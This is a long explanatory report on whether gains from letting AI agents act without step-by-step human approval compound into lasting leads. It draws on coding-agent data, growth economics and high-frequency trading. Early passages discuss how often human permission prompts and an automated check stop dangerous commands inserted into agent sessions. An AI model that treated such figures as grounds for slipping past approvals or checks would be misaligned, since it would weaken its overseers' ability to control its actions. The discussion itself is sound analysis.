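# How small advantages from AI autonomy could compound

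## What it means for an advantage from AI autonomy to compound

AI autonomy means an AI system acting over many steps without a person approving each one. A company, research laboratory or army that allows it may get more done in a day than a rival whose staff approve every step. The gain is often modest at first. Competitors copy some advantages within months, other advantages stay the same size for years, and a few grow until nobody can catch the leader. Economists have puzzled over the growing kind since the nineteenth century. They attribute it to increasing returns, which means that being larger, earlier or more used makes further gains easier.

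### The autonomy premium

Suppose a developer leaves a list of bugs overnight for an AI coding agent, which is a language model with tools for editing files and running commands. If the agent needs approval for each step, it stops at the first one and waits until morning. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally required approval for every file write and command by default, so users could not start a large task and walk away, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. If the agent is allowed to continue alone, it can edit code and run tests overnight, and the developer returns to a set of proposed fixes. The vehicle-automation company Nuro already runs research agents this way, with finished changes ready for human review by morning, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

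The autonomy premium is the proportional improvement in output, speed or cost from letting an AI system act autonomously instead of under step-by-step human control. If a developer and an agent clear 20 faults a week when the developer approves each step, and 25 with the same model and tools but without the approvals, the premium is 25 per cent. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) separate autonomy from capability. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and they grade it by the user's role, from operator at the lowest level to observer at the highest. On that scale, a very capable agent that has to ask before each action ranks below a program that can only do sums but runs all day with nobody watching.

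The premium could be negative if approvals caught many mistakes, but Anthropic's data suggest that they catch few. Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. When the company inserted one dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6 per cent refused it. The automated check that replaces approvals in "auto mode" blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers were working in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, which probably made them careless. Users object more often to larger decisions, rejecting 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents. Anthropic also reports that business customers using auto mode ship about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed code changes), but it gives no method for that figure, and the people who switch to auto mode may already have been heavier users.

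Many developers forgo the advantage of giving AI more autonomy. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) classified 1,535 responses from developers about how much autonomy they would accept for particular tasks. The median response was that AI may produce the work, but that it takes effect only after explicit approval. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newcomers to Claude Code let it run without any approvals in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 per cent. A firm can therefore get ahead for a while with the same technology as its rivals, just by granting permissions that they withhold.

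### Fading, persisting and widening leads

Suppose autonomous agents put one firm 10 per cent ahead of its rival. If the rival closes 30 per cent of the remaining gap each year, the lead is under 2 per cent after five years. If both firms instead grow at 5 per cent a year, the lead stays at 10 per cent. If the leader grows at 7 per cent a year while the rival grows at 5 per cent, the lead reaches about 33 per cent after ten years and keeps growing.

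Only the last of these is compounding, which means that an advantage produces further advantage, so the proportional gap to rivals widens. The absolute gap can widen while the proportional gap stays the same. If two firms start at 110 and 100 and both grow at 5 per cent a year, they reach about 179 and 163 after a decade. The gap has grown from 10 units to 16, but the leader is still 10 per cent ahead.

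An advantage from AI autonomy compounds only if the extra output it produces makes next year's advantage bigger. If an agent that works nights yields 25 per cent more fixes this year and 25 per cent more next year, the lead stays at 25 per cent. The economic literature suggests several ways that extra output could widen the lead.

The oldest of the possible mechanisms is economies of scale, in which a firm pays less per unit when it spreads a fixed cost, such as building a reliable automated check, over more work. Learning by doing is improvement that comes with experience of producing or operating something. Arthur, whose model comes next, cites supersonic aircraft, which improved quickly once real designs had spent time in the air. In a data feedback loop, which is closely related, use produces data, the data improve the product, and the better product attracts more use. Network effects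 make a product more valuable to each customer as more customers use it. *Path Dependence*, an economic-history encyclopedia entry, gives the example of a railway, which gains more from a track gauge when more of the connecting lines use it. A firm that earns more can also buy more computing power or hire better people, and so earn more again. The last mechanism applies only to toolmakers. A company whose coding agents help build its next coding agents gets a better tool for making tools, and this feedback most interests people who worry about runaway AI progress.

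### Arthur's model of two competing technologies

The standard account of how such feedback magnifies a small lead comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur, who published it in 1989. The first version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), takes up a problem that Alfred Marshall had left open. Marshall showed that when several firms with falling costs compete, one of them ends up with the whole market, but he could not say which. To solve this, Arthur added chance to the model and followed the market one buyer at a time.

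Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Buyers arrive singly, choose once and keep what they chose. Half of them, the R buyers, have a natural liking for A; the other half, the S buyers, prefer B. They arrive in random order. What each buyer gets from a technology is a personal starting value plus a bonus for every earlier adopter:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
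| R buyer | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S buyer | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already chosen each technology, r and s measure how much each earlier adopter adds, a_R is larger than b_R, and b_S is larger than a_S.

At first everyone follows personal taste, so A's lead over B grows by one when an R buyer arrives and shrinks by one when an S buyer does, like a running tally of coin tosses. But once A's lead exceeds (b_S − a_S)/s, the bonus from A's extra adopters outweighs an S buyer's preference for B. From then on both kinds of buyer choose A, and each purchase lengthens its lead. The same happens in B's favor once B's lead exceeds (a_R − b_R)/r. A random tally is certain to cross one of these thresholds eventually, and Arthur calls the result lock-in.

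Suppose, for illustration, that each buyer's natural preference is worth 2 points and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. The market then locks in when one technology leads by more than 20 buyers, which takes about 440 purchases on average. If neither technology starts ahead, each is equally likely to win. A head start of five buyers raises A's chance of taking the entire market to 62 per cent, and a head start of ten raises it to 74 per cent. A small early lead therefore improves a technology's odds considerably but doesn't guarantee that it wins, and the eventual winner may be the worse technology. Arthur suggests that petrol engines beat steam in American cars partly because a few petrol designs happened to be better than the steam designs of 1896 to 1898.

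An early lead gained by luck can last only if r and s, the effects of a technology's popularity on its payoff to R and S buyers, are positive. If they are zero, R buyers always choose A and S buyers always choose B, so the market drifts towards an even split whatever happened early on. If they are negative, popularity lowers the payoff, and buyers turn away from whichever technology gets too far ahead.

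The model leaves out much that matters for AI companies. Arthur assumes that the technologies are open to all and that nobody sets prices or acts strategically, whereas a company selling AI agents sets prices and plans its strategy. He also assumes that each new adopter makes a technology more valuable, however many people already use it. Arthur notes that if the gains from experience run out, the two technologies can share the market.

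### What holds a lead back

That last point is a case of diminishing returns, where each addition tends to bring less than the one before. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, where the best dam sites are used first. An agent that fixes faults probably faces something similar, because it fixes the easy ones first and is left with the obscure ones.

Rivals can erode a lead by copying what the leader does, hiring its staff or buying the same tools. Suppose Arthur's model is changed so that B's buyers get half the benefit of every adoption of A, and vice versa. The lead needed for lock-in then doubles from 20 to 40, and the average wait roughly quadruples, to nearly 1,700 purchases. With perfect copying, lock-in never happens. Autonomy that a firm buys from a supplier looks easy to copy. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and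 team plans, so any customer that had gained an edge by switching it on early now competes with firms that got it automatically.

An absorption limit is a slower stage of work, such as review, testing or demand, that stops a gain at one stage from reaching final output. If agents propose 40 fixes overnight and reviewers can check 25 a day, 15 go into a queue. In the model of software production in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), an agent's usable output at a stage is the smaller of the amount it generates and the amount people have time to review. Once reviewers are at capacity, a faster agent only makes the queue longer. The limit can move if reviewing gets faster too.

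### Evidence about AI and evidence about autonomy

Measuring the autonomy premium requires comparing the same AI with and without a person approving its steps. Most studies that seem to measure the value of autonomy instead compare people who have AI with people who don't or, in financial trading, fast machines with slower ones.

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and, unusually, separated supervised agents from agents that work alone. Commits, the bundles of changes that developers record as they work, rose by about 40 per cent with AI autocompletion, by 140 per cent with supervised agents added, and by 180 per cent once developers also used autonomous agents. Adding autonomous agents therefore raised output from 240 to 280 per cent of its original level, a gain of about 17 per cent. That figure may be too high, because it counts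 every commit by an autonomous agent as extra, when the developer might have produced some of them anyway with a supervised one.

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) report even smaller gains in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*. In open-source projects where an autonomous agent was the first visible AI tool, commits rose by 36 per cent relative to similar projects. Where developers already used AI assistants in their editors, the average rise was 4 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero, and an early increase had become a decline by the sixth month. Those projects were also bigger and busier, which may have made agents' changes harder to merge, so prior AI use may not explain the whole difference.

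The comparison problem affects discouraging results too. Sceptics about agents often cite a trial in which experienced developers worked 19 per cent slower with AI. But as *Agentic Much?* (2026) points out, the developers were using an early-2025 agent interactively, so the trial is weak evidence about agents working alone.

Experiments that vary autonomy directly are rare and so far rather artificial. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) ran 240 simulations of a beer supply chain in which prompts told the agents to rely on a human user to different degrees. More autonomy was associated with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer. But the user was a line of code that approved every request, so the simulations could not measure the two effects of supervision that matter most, correcting bad orders and delaying good ones. *HAS-Bench* (2026) runs the same tasks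 with full automation and with human participation. Its simulated people hold information that the agents can get only by asking, which biases the comparison in favour of participation.

Anyone who claims that autonomy will bring lasting dominance therefore has to answer four questions. The first is how large the initial gain is over a rival using the same AI under supervision. For coding agents, the figures above suggest between nothing and 17 per cent. The second is what the gain is used for, since extra experiments that improve the agent itself add more to next year's lead than extra bug fixes that please customers. The third is how fast rivals can copy the gain. Some will need years of their own operating experience, and others only a change of settings. The fourth is what limits the gain, which could be the number of reviewers, the size of the market or a shortage of problems still worth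 solving.

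## When a one-time gain becomes a lasting or growing lead

Suppose two rivals have the same output and both grow at 10 per cent a year. If one lets its AI agents work alone and gets a one-time 10 per cent jump in output, its lead stays at 10 per cent, and the follower reaches each level of output exactly one year later. Economists call this a level effect, meaning a one-time rise in output or capability that leaves the later growth rate unchanged.

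If autonomy instead raises the leader's growth rate from 10 to 11 per cent a year, its lead is under 1 per cent after one year and about 9.5 per cent after ten, still slightly less than the one-time jump would have given it. After 50 years, the lead is 57 per cent. This is a growth-rate effect, a change that makes output or capability grow faster for as long as it lasts. Much of the disagreement about AI and growth is about how long such an effect would last.

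### Reinvesting the gain

A firm with a one-time gain can spend some of the extra output on computers, buildings and equipment, and so produce more again. In the standard model of growth, which the economist Robert Solow published in 1956, reinvestment adds to the gain for a while and then stops. Output in the model is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where A is productivity, K is capital, L is labour and α is capital's share of income, roughly one third. People invest a constant fraction of output. If productivity rises by 10 per cent, output and investment rise by 10 per cent too, and capital eventually grows by as much. But 10 per cent more capital yields only about 3.3 per cent more output. That pays for about 3.3 per cent more capital, which yields another 1.1 per cent of output, and so on. All the rounds together bring the gain to about 15 per cent, after which the extra investment only maintains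 the larger stock of capital.

If capital wears out at 5 per cent a year and the economy grows at 3 per cent, half of the additional gain takes about 13 years to arrive. A single firm can reach that point sooner by borrowing, but it also has to find buyers for the extra output.

The multiplier on the original gain is 1/(1−α), so it rises with α, capital's share of income. If α is one half instead of one third, a 10 per cent productivity gain eventually raises output by 21 per cent.

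### Putting the gain into research

A firm might do better by spending its gain on research. In growth models of the early 1990s, more researchers meant permanently faster growth. Jones (1995) argued that data from industrialised economies contradict this, and modified the best-known of those models to fit the data. In the modified version, long-run growth depends only on things economists usually take as given, such as population growth.

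The same economist sets out the reasoning in a simple form in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021). Leaving aside duplicated effort, the stock of ideas A grows at the rate

R × A^(−β)

where R is research effort and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, 10 per cent more research makes ideas grow 10 per cent faster for ever. If β is positive, the extra research brings the firm to the harder problems sooner, and growth sinks back to its old rate. What remains is a level effect, with the stock of ideas higher by a factor of 1.1^(1/β).

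That factor varies widely between fields. For the American economy as a whole, Jones puts β at about 3, so a permanent 10 per cent increase in research eventually raises the stock of ideas by only 3 per cent. For Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, β is about 0.2, so the same increase eventually makes chips 61 per cent denser than they would have been. Even so, chipmakers ended up needing 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s to keep the doubling going.

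A temporary rise in growth can also last long enough to ruin a competitor. In the chip example, annual growth in density rises from 35 to 38.5 per cent, and about half of the extra growth remains after ten years. By then the leader's chips are 28 per cent denser than those of a rival that has learned nothing from the leader.

A series of one-time gains can also look like steady growth. According to Jones, population growth accounts for only about a fifth of American economic growth since 1950. The rest came from more schooling, a larger share of people doing research and a better allocation of talent and resources, none of which can improve for ever. Yet growth looked steady at the time, at about 2 per cent a year. A firm could likewise appear to grow steadily if it kept getting new AI improvements before its rivals did.

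### What copying does to a lead

The chip example assumed that the rival learns nothing, but ideas spread. As Jones points out, nobody thinks that Luxembourg's economy grows only because of what its own researchers invent.

The usual starting point for modelling this is a short paper about education, *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966). The paper notes that American farmers with more schooling adopted new methods earlier, while less educated farmers sensibly waited to see whether their neighbours did well. In the simplest version of its model, a follower uses the technology that was best some years ago. If the best technology improves by 10 per cent a year, a one-year delay leaves the follower 10 per cent behind, as in the opening example. If it improves by 20 per cent a year, the same delay leaves the follower 20 per cent behind.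 A few months' delay in adopting AI therefore matters more when AI is improving quickly.

Nelson and Phelps thought it more realistic that followers copy faster when there is more to copy. In this version the follower closes a fixed share of the gap each year, and the gap settles at

(leader's growth rate) ÷ (share of the gap closed each year)

If the leader grows at 10 per cent a year and the follower closes 25 per cent of the gap each year by copying, the leader ends up 40 per cent ahead and both grow at 10 per cent. If the leader grows at 11 per cent instead, the lead settles at 44 per cent. Without copying, that extra percentage point of growth opened a gap of 57 per cent in 50 years, and the gap kept widening. With copying, it adds four points to the lead, which then stops widening because the follower also ends up growing at 11 per cent.

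This result depends on the follower copying ever faster as it falls further behind, which a firm without engineers or money may be unable to do. In *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, Benhabib and Spiegel (2002) compare the Nelson–Phelps model with a "logistic" one in which a wider gap makes copying harder. Suppose the leader grows at 10 per cent a year, and the follower would grow at 4 per cent without copying and has a copying rate of 5 per cent. Under Nelson–Phelps, the follower settles at 45 per cent of the leader's level. In the logistic model, copying adds at most 5 percentage points of growth, so the follower grows at no more than 9 per cent and falls behind without limit.

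Benhabib and Spiegel tested both models on the productivity of 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, and the data favoured the logistic model. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling per person in 1960 to keep up with the United States. Of the 27 countries below that threshold, 22 fell further behind. This is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would have been, because the threshold was estimated from the same data. Companies can also hire experts much faster than countries can educate a population, so fewer companies should keep falling behind.

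AI may speed up copying too. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, suggest that it could automate reverse engineering and let anyone who can afford the machines imitate the best technology almost immediately. They expect innovators to respond by patenting less and keeping more secrets.

### An equation for the gap

One equation can hold all of these forces. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has estimated it for AI companies:

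dg/dt = a + (f − δ)g

The gap, g, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's, so g = 0 means they are level and g = 0.2 means the leader is about 22 per cent ahead. The leader's extra growth, a, is the growth advantage it would have even without a lead. Feedback strength, f, is how much an existing lead adds to the leader's relative growth, for instance by attracting customers whose data improve the product. The catch-up rate, δ, is the share of the gap that the follower closes each year by copying, hiring or buying.

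For a one-time gain, a is zero and the leader starts with, say, a 10 per cent lead. If followers close 25 per cent of the gap a year and there is no feedback, the lead halves in less than three years. If f is also 0.25, feedback exactly offsets copying and the lead stays at 10 per cent. If f is 0.30, the lead doubles in about 14 years and keeps growing. In this model, a one-time gain becomes a growing lead only if feedback is stronger than copying.

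If autonomy also gives the leader extra growth every year, a lead develops even without feedback. In the table, the two rivals start level, with a = 0.05 and δ = 0.25.

| Leader's advantage after | f = 0 | f = 0.15 | f = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.5% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| 2 years | 8% | 9% | 11% |
| 5 years | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| 10 years | 20% | 37% | 91% |
| 20 years | 22% | 54% | 457% |
| Eventually | 22% | 65% | no limit |

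The lead levels off at 65 per cent when f is 0.15 and never levels off when f is 0.30. After two years, however, the two leads differ by less than two percentage points, and few companies can measure a rival's output that precisely. While the lead is small, f and δ have little effect on it, and nearly all of its growth comes from a. A company that pulls ahead quickly in its first two years has therefore shown that it has a high a, which is almost no evidence about whether its lead will compound. Finding that out would require measuring the feedback itself, for example by checking whether the extra customers the company won in one year improved its product the next.

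A lead that eventually settles can still be unlimited for practical purposes. With f at 0.24, just below the catch-up rate, the lead settles only after centuries, at nearly 150 times the follower's output. In reality, feedback and copying would also change along the way. If Benhabib and Spiegel are right, δ falls when the follower is far behind, which helps the leader. But a leader that reaches the hard research problems first has a smaller f, possibly a negative one.

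### Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity

Economists usually state their forecasts of AI's contribution to national productivity in percentage points of growth per year. This makes it easy to mistake a one-time rise in the level of productivity for a lasting increase in its growth rate.

The best-known low forecast comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks, and forecasts that total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) will rise by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. The OECD's productivity compendium gives his forecast for output per hour worked as a gain of about 0.12 percentage points a year (OECD, 2026).

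The OECD's own economists are more optimistic. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, forecast that AI will add 0.2 to 1.3 points a year to growth in labour productivity over ten years. They multiply three things:

- the gain when a worker uses AI for a suitable task, which they put at 30 per cent on the basis of experiments;
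- the share of tasks that AI can speed up, which runs from 10 to 30 per cent in farming, mining and construction and from 50 to 80 per cent in fields such as finance and software;
- the share of firms using AI in their core business, which they expect to reach between 30 and about 60 per cent in the United States by 2034, depending on whether AI spreads as slowly as electricity or as fast as mobile phones.

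For example, if AI raises productivity by 30 per cent on suitable tasks, 40 per cent of tasks are suitable, and the share of firms using AI rises by 50 points, overall productivity rises by 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.50, or 6 per cent. Reinvestment brings that to about 9 per cent, or roughly 0.9 points of extra growth a year over ten years. If firms have stopped adopting AI by then, the calculation gives no extra growth in the eleventh year. Treated as a one-time gain, the OECD's range means that labour productivity would be between 2 and 14 per cent higher after a decade. An earlier OECD paper, *Miracle or Myth*, forecasts 0.25 to 0.6 points of extra growth a year for total factor productivity and 0.4 to 0.9 for labour productivity. The ratio between the two is close to Solow's multiplier of 1.5.

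The gains could continue past 2034 because many firms would not have finished adopting AI by then, and because the estimates of which tasks suit AI are based on the language models of 2023, with or without additional software. AI has long since surpassed those models. Each better generation of AI adds its own one-time gain, so growth stays higher as long as better generations keep coming.

The last comparable boost to productivity growth, from computers and the internet, was temporary. They added an estimated 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth in the mid-1990s, about the same as the top of the range for AI. According to the OECD, American labour productivity grew by 2.3 per cent a year from 2000 to 2007 and by less than half that from 2010 to 2019. The financial crisis probably explains some of the slowdown, but one would also expect growth to slow once most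 offices had computers.

Recent statistics are not yet enough to distinguish the two kinds of effect. American labour productivity grew by 2.2 per cent in 2024 and, on early estimates, by 1.7 per cent in 2025, but the OECD treats such figures as at most tentative signs of an effect from AI. It also cites a survey of 12,000 European firms in which adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4 per cent in the short run. That is a one-time difference between firms with and without AI, and it doesn't isolate the effect of autonomy. National figures also don't show whether any firm is gaining a lead over its rivals. Productivity can rise by a percentage point a year without any firm getting ahead if they all adopt the same agents at the same time.

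### Lasting growth and weak links

Aghion and colleagues show how automation could raise growth permanently. When machines take over work from people, α rises, and so does Solow's multiplier. If productivity grows at 1 per cent a year, output per person grows at 1.5 per cent with α at one third and at 2 per cent with α at one half. If machines can do everything, α reaches one, each round of reinvestment is as large as the one before, and growth speeds up for as long as the machines keep improving. But automation has gone on since the Industrial Revolution, and growth and capital's share of income still stayed fairly stable for most of the twentieth century.

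Aghion and colleagues apply the same idea to research. Automating some research tasks once gives only a level effect if ideas get harder to find, but automating more of them every year keeps effective research effort growing without new hires, which is what Jones's model requires for growth to last. For example, if 100 researchers are spread over 100 tasks and machines take over half of the tasks, each remaining task gets two researchers. When machines take over half of the rest, each gets four. If machines took over 2 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, ideas would grow by about 1.3 per cent a year with a constant number of researchers, according to the formula of Aghion and colleagues. (This assumes that β is 3 and that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily plenty of one task makes up for a shortage of another, is one half.) Whether AI research could go further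 and accelerate itself depends on other elasticities, which are in dispute.

The main objection is that the tasks machines do badly come to dominate. Economists call these tasks weak links, and the effect is a form of Baumol's cost disease, in which the sectors hardest to improve take up a growing share of the economy. Jones observes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive.

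Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate that if AI did all of that work with infinite productivity, national output would rise by only about 2 per cent, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If AI did the same for all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, output would rise by just under a fifth at their preferred elasticity of 0.3, rise by half at 0.5, and more than triple at 0.75. The strength of the objection therefore depends heavily on the elasticity, which is hard to measure.

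Weak links probably constrain a single company less than a whole economy, because a company can more easily buy what it lacks from outside. If its agents write more code than its staff can review, it can hire more reviewers, at least until its competitors try to hire the same people.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time in a model where automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. They run this simulation under three assumptions: 3 per cent of tasks are never automated, the human share shrinks towards zero, or every task is eventually automated. Growth ends up low in the first case and explosive in the last, yet they find the paths "indistinguishable for the next 75 years". This is the same problem as with the look-alike leads, but on a larger scale. If machines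 everywhere improve as fast as computers have, incomes in the fully automated case explode around 2060.

Jones and Tonetti's measurements are fragile. They asked ChatGPT to identify which tasks had been automated in each period, a step they call heroic. On their central estimate, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that minimum drops to 0.1. Some critics also think the simulated growth is much too slow. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, against 13 per cent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. Its forecast is higher mainly because Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner.

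## High-frequency trading: competing on microseconds

High-frequency trading firms use programs that buy and sell securities within fractions of a second, without a person approving the orders. They have done this for about two decades, long enough to show what happens to a lead when every serious competitor trades autonomously. Exchanges log every message they receive, so economists can measure these leads much more precisely than leads in software or AI.

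### One race

A stock exchange keeps an order book for each stock, a list of standing offers to buy and sell, sorted by price and then by age. Many of these offers come from market makers, firms that offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. Market makers earn their income from the difference between the two prices, called the spread.

Suppose a market maker in New York is offering 1,000 units of a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, at $100.01 each. In Chicago, the price of a futures contract on the same index jumps, and each unit of the fund is now worth $100.05. The market maker's price is stale, or out of date. Anyone who buys all 1,000 units before the market maker withdraws the offer gains $40.

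Three trading firms see the jump and send orders to buy, while the market maker sends a cancellation. Firm A's order arrives first. The cancellation arrives 6 microseconds (millionths of a second) later, firm B's order after 9 microseconds and firm C's after 40. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so A buys everything and makes $40 at the market maker's expense. B and C each get a notice that their order failed and earn nothing, even though B was much faster than C.

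This is latency arbitrage, where latency is the delay between a signal and the response to it. The competing firms all had the same information. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, attribute the profit to the exchange's rules. If an exchange processes messages one at a time, one firm has to be first, even when all the firms see the same news at the same moment and use the same equipment.

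A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to a flash of light. On the London Stock Exchange in 2015, the fastest response to an exchange message took 29 microseconds, according to *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021). A machine that fast could react more than 8,000 times in the time a person takes to react once. People therefore write the rules and set the limits beforehand, and the program places the orders. The rules can be simple, such as buying the fund whenever the futures price rises by more than a certain amount. The autonomy premium looked modest for coding agents, but it accounts for all of a firm's winnings in a latency race, because a firm that stopped to approve its orders would never win. Autonomy lets a firm compete but doesn't put it ahead, since all its rivals have it too.

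Budish and colleagues studied the same pair of products as in the example, S&P 500 futures in Chicago and a fund in New York. The median opportunity to profit from a gap between the two prices lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Firms had become about 14 times faster at taking these opportunities, but the profit per opportunity stayed roughly the same. This one trade was worth about $75 million a year in total.

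### Counting the races

Ordinary trading data show who bought a share but not who tried to buy it and came second, because a failed order never changes the order book. Aquilina and colleagues instead used the London Stock Exchange's message log, which includes the rejections. Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain the log. The log held about 2.2 billion messages on the 350 largest British shares, from 43 trading days between August and October 2015.

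The researchers counted a race when at least two participants went for the same share at the same price, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive too close together for the second sender to have been reacting to the first, which usually meant within about 180 microseconds and never more than 500.

The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4 per cent of races the first message to reach the exchange lost, because small random delays inside the exchange's computers let another overtake it. An average share's races lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day, and 22 per cent of its trading volume took place in that time.

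The average race was worth about £2 to the winner, and in one race in five the winner had lost money a second later. But Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth about £60 million a year in British shares and about $5 billion a year in shares worldwide. They extrapolated the global figure from nine weeks of data on one exchange, and it ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how far apart two messages can be and still count as a race. It excludes futures, bonds and currencies, where firms also race.

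Six firms won 82 per cent of the races and were the first loser in about 85 per cent. The most successful firm won 21 per cent and was first loser in another 18 per cent. The next won 18 per cent and was first loser in 27 per cent. The top six were therefore far ahead of everyone else, though none of them was far ahead of the other five.

Much of their profit came from slower firms. About 90 per cent of races ended with someone taking the stale offer, and 10 per cent with someone cancelling it in time. The top six did about 80 per cent of the taking, while other participants had posted 58 per cent of the offers taken.

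### Whether the fastest firms stay ahead

Nine weeks of data cannot show whether the same firms keep winning. *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) followed 16 firms trading 25 large Swedish shares from 2010 to 2014. The fastest firm in a given month earned about 51,000 kronor a day on these shares, the next four about 26,000 each, and the rest about 11,000 each. After accounting for a firm's speed rank, the researchers found that its reaction time in microseconds made no detectable difference to its revenue. The fastest firms earned more by winning more trades, with no clear evidence that they also earned more per krona traded.

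Two upgrades by the Stockholm exchange suggest that speed improved firms' results. In 2011 and again in 2012, the exchange began selling a faster connection to firms that kept their computers in its data centre. Three firms moved up the speed ranking and four moved down, and those that moved up improved their results relative to those that fell. The sample of seven firms is tiny, but the upgrades show that firms could gain rank by buying a better connection.

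High earners tended to remain high earners. A firm whose revenue was one standard deviation above average in one month was, on average, 0.63 standard deviations above it in the next. This doesn't show whether the leaders' advantage was growing, because Baron and colleagues rescaled the results every month so that the spread between firms was always the same. A better test is the concentration of the industry's revenue, which they measured with the Herfindahl index. The index is the sum of the squared market shares, so it is 1 for a monopoly and 0.33 for three equal firms. If leads had compounded, it should have climbed towards 1. Instead, it stayed between about 0.28 and 0.35 for five years, with no significant trend.

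The gap in speed among the top five firms nearly disappeared. The fastest firm cut its reaction time from about 62 microseconds to 10, while the average for the top five fell from over 1,280 microseconds to almost the same level. Yet the industry's total revenue rose slightly. Firms that had just started trading a share were slower than established ones, earned less and were more likely to give up.

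Being first therefore stayed valuable even as the leader's margin shrank. In the worked race, A would have made the same $40 if it had beaten the cancellation by 100 microseconds instead of 6. Extra speed could protect A against a rival's next upgrade, but it could not increase the prize. When profit depends only on rank, a tiny advantage can earn a lot of money, and enlarging that advantage earns little more.

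Lack of money to reinvest was probably not the obstacle. Baron and colleagues examined the accounts of five large trading firms and found trading profit margins of 27 to 65 per cent. The leaders could easily afford faster equipment, but so could several of their rivals.

### From cable to microwave

The Chicago to New York route shows how long a purchased lead lasted. The first fibre-optic cable followed railway lines and was about 300 miles longer than a straight line. In 2010 Spread Networks opened a much straighter cable, at an estimated cost of $300 million according to Budish and colleagues. It carried a signal there and back in 13.33 milliseconds. The company's head of product marketing said 13 milliseconds was the fastest time anyone could realistically achieve, WatersTechnology's *Spread Networks Lights Chicago-NY Link* reported at the launch.

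He was right about cables, but by the end of the same year the first microwave network was carrying prices between the two cities from tower to tower. Microwave links were about 30 per cent faster than cable, because light travels about a third more slowly through glass than through air. *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York* (Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest, 2013) found from price data alone that the one-way delay between the markets fell by 3 milliseconds from April 2010 to August 2012, first because of the new cable and then because of microwaves.

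For two years the microwave users had a real advantage. American regulators limited the number of licences, so only a small group of firms had access. In the winter of 2012–13, one of the network operators stopped reserving its capacity for a few traders and began selling the latest prices to anyone who subscribed. Other operators soon did the same. Shkilko and Sokolov (2016), in *Every cloud has a silver lining*, used the weather to test how this affected the microwave users' advantage. Heavy rain and snow disrupt microwaves, so in bad weather the fastest firms had to fall back on cable. In 2011 and 2012, bad weather led to fewer trades and narrower spreads in New York. From 2013 it had no detectable effect, as one would expect if microwaves no longer gave anyone much of an edge.

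In the gap equation, the operator's decision raised the catch-up rate almost overnight. The early users' two years of extra profits did not protect them, because their rivals could subscribe too. The early users also could not have kept widening the gap for long. Light in a vacuum would need about 8.5 milliseconds for the round trip, so no technology can cut the 2010 cable's time by more than 36 per cent, and microwaves had already achieved most of that reduction.

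Firms kept spending anyway. *Speeding light, mitigating loss*, an article from the optics society SPIE, reports that the network company euNetworks laid a 7-kilometre cable of hollow-core fibre to the London Stock Exchange in 2022. Light in this fibre travels mostly through air instead of glass, which saves about 11 microseconds over that distance. That is more than the usual winning margin in the London races of 2015.

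The evidence suggests much more strongly that firms had to keep spending to stay ahead than that their leads compounded. Established firms did have some lasting advantage over newcomers, perhaps from experience and closely guarded code. This advantage kept a handful of firms at the top but was not enough for any one of them to take over.

### Benefits and costs for other investors

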